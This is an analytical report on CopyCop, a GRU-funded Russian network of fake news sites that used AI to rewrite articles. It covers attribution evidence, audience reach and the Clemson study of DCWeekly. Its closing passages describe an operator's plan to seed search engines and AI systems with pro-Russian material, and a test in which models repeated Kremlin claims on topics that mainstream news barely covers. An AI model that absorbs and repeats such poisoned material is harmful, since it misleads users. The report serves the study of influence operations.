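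The documents describe the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute founded by the far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin. In June 2019 the Center's head, Valery Korovin, proposed to the Ministry of Defence "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". In March 2021 Korovin said he and Dougan were "one team". The Center's deputy director was Yuri Khoroshevsky, the GRU officer. Two European security officials told the Post that his real name was Khoroshenky and that he served in Unit 29155, which also carries out sabotage.

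According to the documents, Khoroshevsky made payments directly into Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022 and often met him and Korovin. He also sent Korovin tasks for Dougan and other foreign journalists. In one case he demanded that they report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries, and promised bonuses. Korovin and Khoroshevsky ostensibly supported Dougan's application for Russian citizenship, which he received in the summer of 2023, but pointed out that he had few other options because he was wanted in the United States.

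The link to the websites is fairly direct. By mid-2023 Dougan was boasting to Korovin about DCWeekly's readership and explaining that he used AI to fill it with translated Russian news in a tone critical of NATO. Clemson dates the switch to AI rewriting somewhat later, to 20 September, so Dougan may have been experimenting before then, or the Post's date may be imprecise. In spring 2024, when the Chicago Chronicle was blocked and his sites had trouble reaching Western AI systems, he asked Korovin for money for his own server, which was running by the summer.

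Dougan told the Post that he didn't know Korovin or Khoroshevsky, that "no one sends me money for anything" and that the documents must be fabrications. Korovin called most of the claims absurd, and Dugin denied any affiliation with the GRU.

The US government took a similar position on 31 December 2024, when the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on the Center and Korovin in a press release, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*. According to the release, the GRU directed and funded the Center's use of generative AI, and helped pay for the AI server, at least 100 websites, and the rent of the apartment that housed the server. The release doesn't mention Dougan, but the server and websites it describes closely match those in the Post's account.

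The finding carries weight because the Treasury can draw on secret intelligence. But the release presents no evidence, and some of its wording is close to the Post's. Both describe a GRU unit that oversees "sabotage, political interference operations" and cyberwarfare against the West, and say that the Center directs and subsidises the work. The Treasury may have relied partly on the same documents, or on the article itself.

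The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) put Dougan under sanctions on 15 December 2025. It names CopyCop but is cautiously worded, describing Dougan as "publicly accused" of operating the network. It cites reports from Western authorities and investigators that link him to the GRU and the Center, "suggesting" that he receives support and direction. The decision relies on these findings and adds no evidence of its own. It gives Dougan's birth date as December 1976, about four years later than his age in Lyndell's account implies.

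By September 2025 Recorded Future had also strengthened its assessment, saying that Dougan "very likely" ran the websites with support from the Center and the GRU. It cited the Post and the Treasury for the connection. For two years, then, much of the public case for GRU involvement was based on one set of documents from an unnamed intelligence service.

### What the hacked files add

The files published on 10 November 2026 came from a different source. Raw Story reports that a pro-Ukrainian hacking group calling itself BORSCHT posted them. CORRECTIV and The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, had seen them beforehand. Bernhard describes a reconstruction of Dougan's desktop that contains chats from several messaging apps, emails, documents, photographs and browser data.

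The hackers had an obvious interest in embarrassing Russia, and a leak of this kind can mix forged documents with real ones. CORRECTIV spot-checked the files, and Ling found his own exchanges with Dougan in them, hundreds of messages going back more than three years. That is good evidence that much of the material is real, but not that the messages from the GRU are. Dougan's confirmation to NewsGuard that the leak is authentic matters more, because he had every reason to call it a forgery, as he had called the Post's documents.

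The files also cast doubt on that earlier denial. Lyndell reports that Dougan sent the Post's article to all his friends, said he loved the photograph, and became convinced that a friend had leaked the information. He was angry enough to consider suing. It's hard to see why he would look for a leaker if the documents were fabricated.

Hock reports that the files confirm that the Center financed Dougan's work. Khoroshevsky's proofs of payment for the websites are better evidence of this than the bank transfers in the Post's account. Lyndell says that Dougan also acted as a small cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU, so Khoroshevsky's transfers could have been payments for cryptocurrency.

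Dougan doesn't seem to have made much money from the network. In July 2022 a friend sent him 70,000 roubles to help him reach the bank balance of 165,000 roubles, just under $2,000, that he needed to apply for a residence permit. This was three months after the first transfer from Khoroshevsky that the Post describes. He probably spent most of the GRU's money on running costs.

Dougan was in regular contact with Russian intelligence, and not only with the GRU. His work for the Center goes back to 2021, when it wanted him to handle the website and video streams of a planned foundation. Bernhard reports that Dougan joined Korovin's team for meetings in central Moscow every few weeks. According to Raw Story, he also kept in touch with the FSB, Russia's main domestic security agency, and in June 2026 recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his handler there.

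The proofs of payment predate the sites Dougan launched in early 2024, but the GRU was also paying for his server that summer, so those sites are unlikely to have been a private venture. Insikt had rated state support only a realistic possibility, but it is now close to certain.

It is less clear how far the GRU directed the work. The Treasury says the GRU directed the use of AI, but the orders the Post describes were about reporting on the war, not which articles to rewrite or how to word the prompts. Dougan explained the AI method to Korovin and asked for the server, so the automated newspapers look more like his idea, which the Center and the GRU then paid for.

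## How far the articles reached, and why the report was cited

The GRU helped pay for a system that published thousands of rewritten articles, but there is hardly any evidence that many people read them. Nearly all the attention researchers have measured went to a small number of stories that people invented and that influencers and Russian outlets then promoted. Insikt Group distinguished these two kinds of content when it described the network in May 2024, but mixed them up when it judged the network's success.

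### Highgrove House and the cocaine flight

On 1 April 2024 the London Crier published an article claiming that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles, for £20 million. Several prominent social media accounts shared the story, and Recorded Future found that one post about it had more than 250,000 views in 24 hours. Portal Kombat's Pravda websites, the Doppelgänger accounts and the Russian embassy reportedly spread it too.

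That post's 250,000 views are the only audience figure in the May 2024 report, and they don't show how many people opened the article. Social media platforms generally count a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so many of those views probably came from people who scrolled past.

A week earlier, the Boston Times had accused the Ukrainian government of receiving a cocaine shipment during Zelensky's visit to Argentina for President Javier Milei's inauguration. It cited a post on the blogging site Medium that described witness statements and a YouTube video of a supposed phone call between Argentine drug traffickers. Fact-checkers at the Italian site Open debunked both. The Foreign Ministry's journal, the Portal Kombat sites and a website called the Intel Drop promoted the story, but Insikt gives no view counts for it.

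The operators had better figures, because their Matomo counter recorded visits to each site, but Insikt couldn't get past its login page.

### The claim that AI propaganda had proved viable

Insikt concluded from growing social media engagement with the operators' content that they had "likely demonstrated the viability of AI-generated disinformation at scale". That doesn't follow, because the growth it described was in engagement with the stories made by people. The success of the Highgrove story doesn't show that anyone wanted to read the reworded news around it.

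Six weeks later, Insikt reached a rather different view in Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The operators had set up 120 new websites, registering nearly all the domains between 10 and 12 May, immediately after the first report came out. The sites, with names such as Conservative Compass and Red State Report, had 1,041 invented journalists, usually ten per site. They published rewritten articles from Breitbart, the New York Post and Russian state media within 24 hours of the originals. But by early June, social media accounts had shared hardly any of the AI-written articles.

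The one exception was a new French site, Média Alternatif, which seems to have drawn attention with stories that people had probably written. One claimed that a student called Samir Hamdaoui had died in police custody after a pro-Palestinian demonstration in Paris. The YouTube video behind it had about 13,000 views, but one of two posts that promoted the article with the slogan "Down with Macron!" had over a million. A story on the fake Houston Post accused Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of helping a Russian steelmaker evade sanctions, but its video had only 2,700 views by early June.

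Stories made by people could therefore also fail, and promotion by accounts with large followings probably mattered more than whether a person wrote the text. "Human-made" is also imprecise, since Insikt thought the videos probably used AI-generated faces and voices.

The new sites were less than a month old, and Insikt published no figures for their AI-written articles, so its comparison is rough. It still wrote that networks of this kind were "unlikely to garner significant attention" before the American election. That is hard to reconcile with its May report, unless "viable" meant only that the method was cheap and kept working.

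In that sense the May claim holds up quite well. The operators didn't need anyone to share a rewritten story about a delayed NASA launch, as long as it helped the site pass for a newspaper. Exposure had also done them little harm, because they could fill 120 replacement sites with news almost at once. Researchers at Clemson used DCWeekly to test a separate question, whether visitors found such a site believable.

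### What changed at DCWeekly after the switch

DCWeekly switched from copying articles to rewriting them with AI on a known date in September 2023, which gave Wack and colleagues an unusual chance to compare the same propaganda site before and after. They downloaded almost every post before the operation was publicly exposed and analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day.

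The site's output had slowed markedly in the two months before the switch. Comparing its later output with those two months would have exaggerated the increase, so the researchers used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline. They also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits a trend to the weekly output on each side of the switch and measures the jump between the two. The jump was statistically significant, but this method relies heavily on the weeks closest to the switch, including the slow ones, so the 2.4 figure is the safer measure.

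It isn't obvious why a language model would have raised output, since copying an article word for word takes less work than rewriting it. One plausible explanation is that AI gave the operators more sources to copy from. Another is that they automated more of the process at the same time, in which case the slowdown may have been when they were building the new system. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other changes inside the operation.

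They also found that the mix of topics had become more diverse. A topic model, which sorts words that tend to occur together into topics, estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. The researchers then calculated each article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it was spread across them:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of 0, and with natural logarithms the maximum is about 3.3. The average rose by 55 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.45, though the paper calls this almost twice as high. The rise is roughly the difference between an article split 92 to 8 between two topics and one split 83 to 17.

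Average entropy measures the mix of topics within each article rather than the variety of the whole site. If DCWeekly had published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, the average would have been zero. Individual articles did mix more topics, which could partly be a result of the rewriting. The wider range of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole had broadened.

A second language model scored how well certain descriptions fitted the articles from June and October 2023:

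| Description | June (before) | October (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

More coverage of violence was to be expected after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, but the increases in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers couldn't tell whether the operators had chosen the new mix of topics or simply ended up with it, though the operators had little reason to want less American news on a site posing as a Washington newspaper.

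For the survey, the researchers randomly selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and agreed on the main claim of each. They recruited American adults, balanced by age, gender and politics, and showed each person articles from only one of the periods. The analysis covered 880 people. Participants rated how much they agreed with the article's claim and how credible they found the website, both on scales from 1 to 5.

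Reading the articles raised agreement substantially above the baseline in both groups. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by 0.012, which is well within chance (p = 0.513). Participants were no less willing to share the AI-rewritten articles than the copied ones.

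The copied articles came largely from The Gateway Pundit and RT, whose professional writers produce slanted stories, so matching them was a respectable result for a language model in 2023. But the survey used only ten articles from each period. A different selection could have given a different result, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds were equally persuasive. Participants were also given the articles to read, whereas on the open web the hard part was attracting readers, and by June 2024 CopyCop's AI articles were mostly failing to do that.

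### Who cited the report, and for what

Researchers had expected something like CopyCop for years. Wack and colleagues cite warnings going back to 2019 that language models could save propagandists time and money. Clemson's December 2023 report, quoted by VOA (2024), said the DCWeekly scheme might be "a glimpse into the future of influence operations". In March 2024 Insikt published an exercise in which its analysts used AI to produce disinformation, and predicted that influence networks would use AI to produce more content and tailor it to specific audiences. The May report presented a real case, a month before the European elections and six months before the US election.

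The report also contained quotable evidence. Readers of most research on influence operations have to trust an analysis of servers or account behaviour, but here anyone could read the instruction to attack Macron's policies. The Economist's *A Russia-linked network uses AI to rewrite real news stories* (2024) reproduced that prompt and the note about Republicans and Democrats, and gave the total of 19,000 articles. The magazine compared this total with a former KGB general's boast that his service had published almost 5,000 articles in 1981, which it called "rookie numbers". The comparison overstates CopyCop's reach, because the KGB's articles appeared in newspapers that already had readers. The Economist also doubted that such crude efforts would persuade discerning readers.

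*Incident 680*, the AI Incident Database's entry on CopyCop, cites the report as one of its three sources. The entry is automatically classified as intentional misuse, under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". It lists OpenAI as the alleged developer of the system, in line with Insikt's judgement. Another source, an article by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, concluded that America's adversaries "did not significantly affect the results" of the 2024 elections.

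Other investigators used the report to identify new parts of the network. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) linked CopyCop to sites aimed at that summer's French parliamentary elections, based on the sites' technical features and promotion on Telegram.

Wack and colleagues cite the report in a scholarly paper as evidence that DCWeekly's successors also used AI. Official bodies have taken up the name CopyCop more visibly than they have cited the report. SGDSN lists domains linked to CopyCop in an annex to its report on Storm-1516. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), but it concerns Insikt's findings of September 2025 and carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

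### Two errors that spread with it

Insikt counted 19,000 articles in total as of March 2024, but some summaries gave that number as a monthly rate. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, wrote "over 19,000 articles per month" in its database entry *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, wrote in *How a Russia-linked network of fake news sites is spreading misinformation* that CopyCop had published 19,000 false texts in a month. "False" is also misleading, since most of the articles were probably slanted versions of real news.

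The mistake may have started with confusion over when the network began publishing. Insikt said it had identified the network in early March, and the operators had registered the Boston Times in January. But The Economist and the AI Incident Database both wrote that the network had begun publishing in early March, which would make 19,000 articles by the end of March a month's output. Detector Media gives the same starting date in much the same words as The Economist, so it may well have taken the date from there.

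The other error was to present the method as a new discovery. The Economist said CopyCop was new because it rewrote real news with language models, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Russian Network Pushes Fake Political News* reported the discovery of "a major new Russian disinformation campaign". Clemson researchers had documented the same rewriting on DCWeekly five months earlier, and Insikt linked to their work.

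### Whether others copied the model

Insikt said influence operations would probably adopt "hybrid models" that combined large volumes of AI-written content with targeted stories made by people. It added that other operations would probably follow CopyCop soon if it built engagement and lasted. DCWeekly had already used a hybrid model in 2023, so the forecast was about the method spreading to other operations.

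CopyCop was still active in September 2025, when it had more than 300 websites. Recorded Future judged that its methods had improved only marginally. In November 2025, the wider Storm-1516 operation released a video in the style of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, falsely claiming that investigators had found $14 million in cash in the office of Zelensky's former chief of staff. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025), the video got 4 million views across 4,300 posts.

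Most of that reach seems to have come from people with followings. Hock reports that the operation relies on a network of influencers, who have brought it significant reach in some cases. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject describes leaked internal reports that attribute millions of views to 17 to 19 "counterparties". The operation's own staff apparently wrote those reports to show off its successes, so the numbers may be inflated, but the staff still credited these partners rather than the websites.

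There is much less evidence that other operations copied CopyCop's use of a mass of AI-written news as cover for a few invented stories. Bernhard (2026), in *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen*, found that Matryoshka, another Russian campaign, reached hardly anyone with fake media reports before German state elections. Russian state media have used AI for more ordinary work. Filip (2026), in *Anthropic*, relays the company's finding that Sputnik Moldova and RIA Novosti used Claude to translate articles and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, into Russian. Neither case involves using AI-written news as cover in this way.

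A Canadian case suggests that AI-generated content can sometimes reach an audience without that help. The AI Incident Database describes a group of purportedly AI-generated YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession and allegedly drew nearly 40 million views. YouTube recommends videos to people who have never heard of the channel, an advantage a fake local newspaper doesn't have.

The rewritten articles may also have had an audience that Insikt didn't consider in May 2024. Wannenmacher reports that in an undated document among the hacked files, Dougan explained how a steady supply of rewritten articles would make his sites more visible in search engines. He also wanted AI systems to draw on pro-Russian material when answering questions. An article could then influence people who never visited the site, even if nobody shared it.

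There is no proof that he changed the answers of any well-known chatbot, but the weakness he hoped to exploit is real. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of its 128 answers. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the rate for ordinary news questions is probably much lower.
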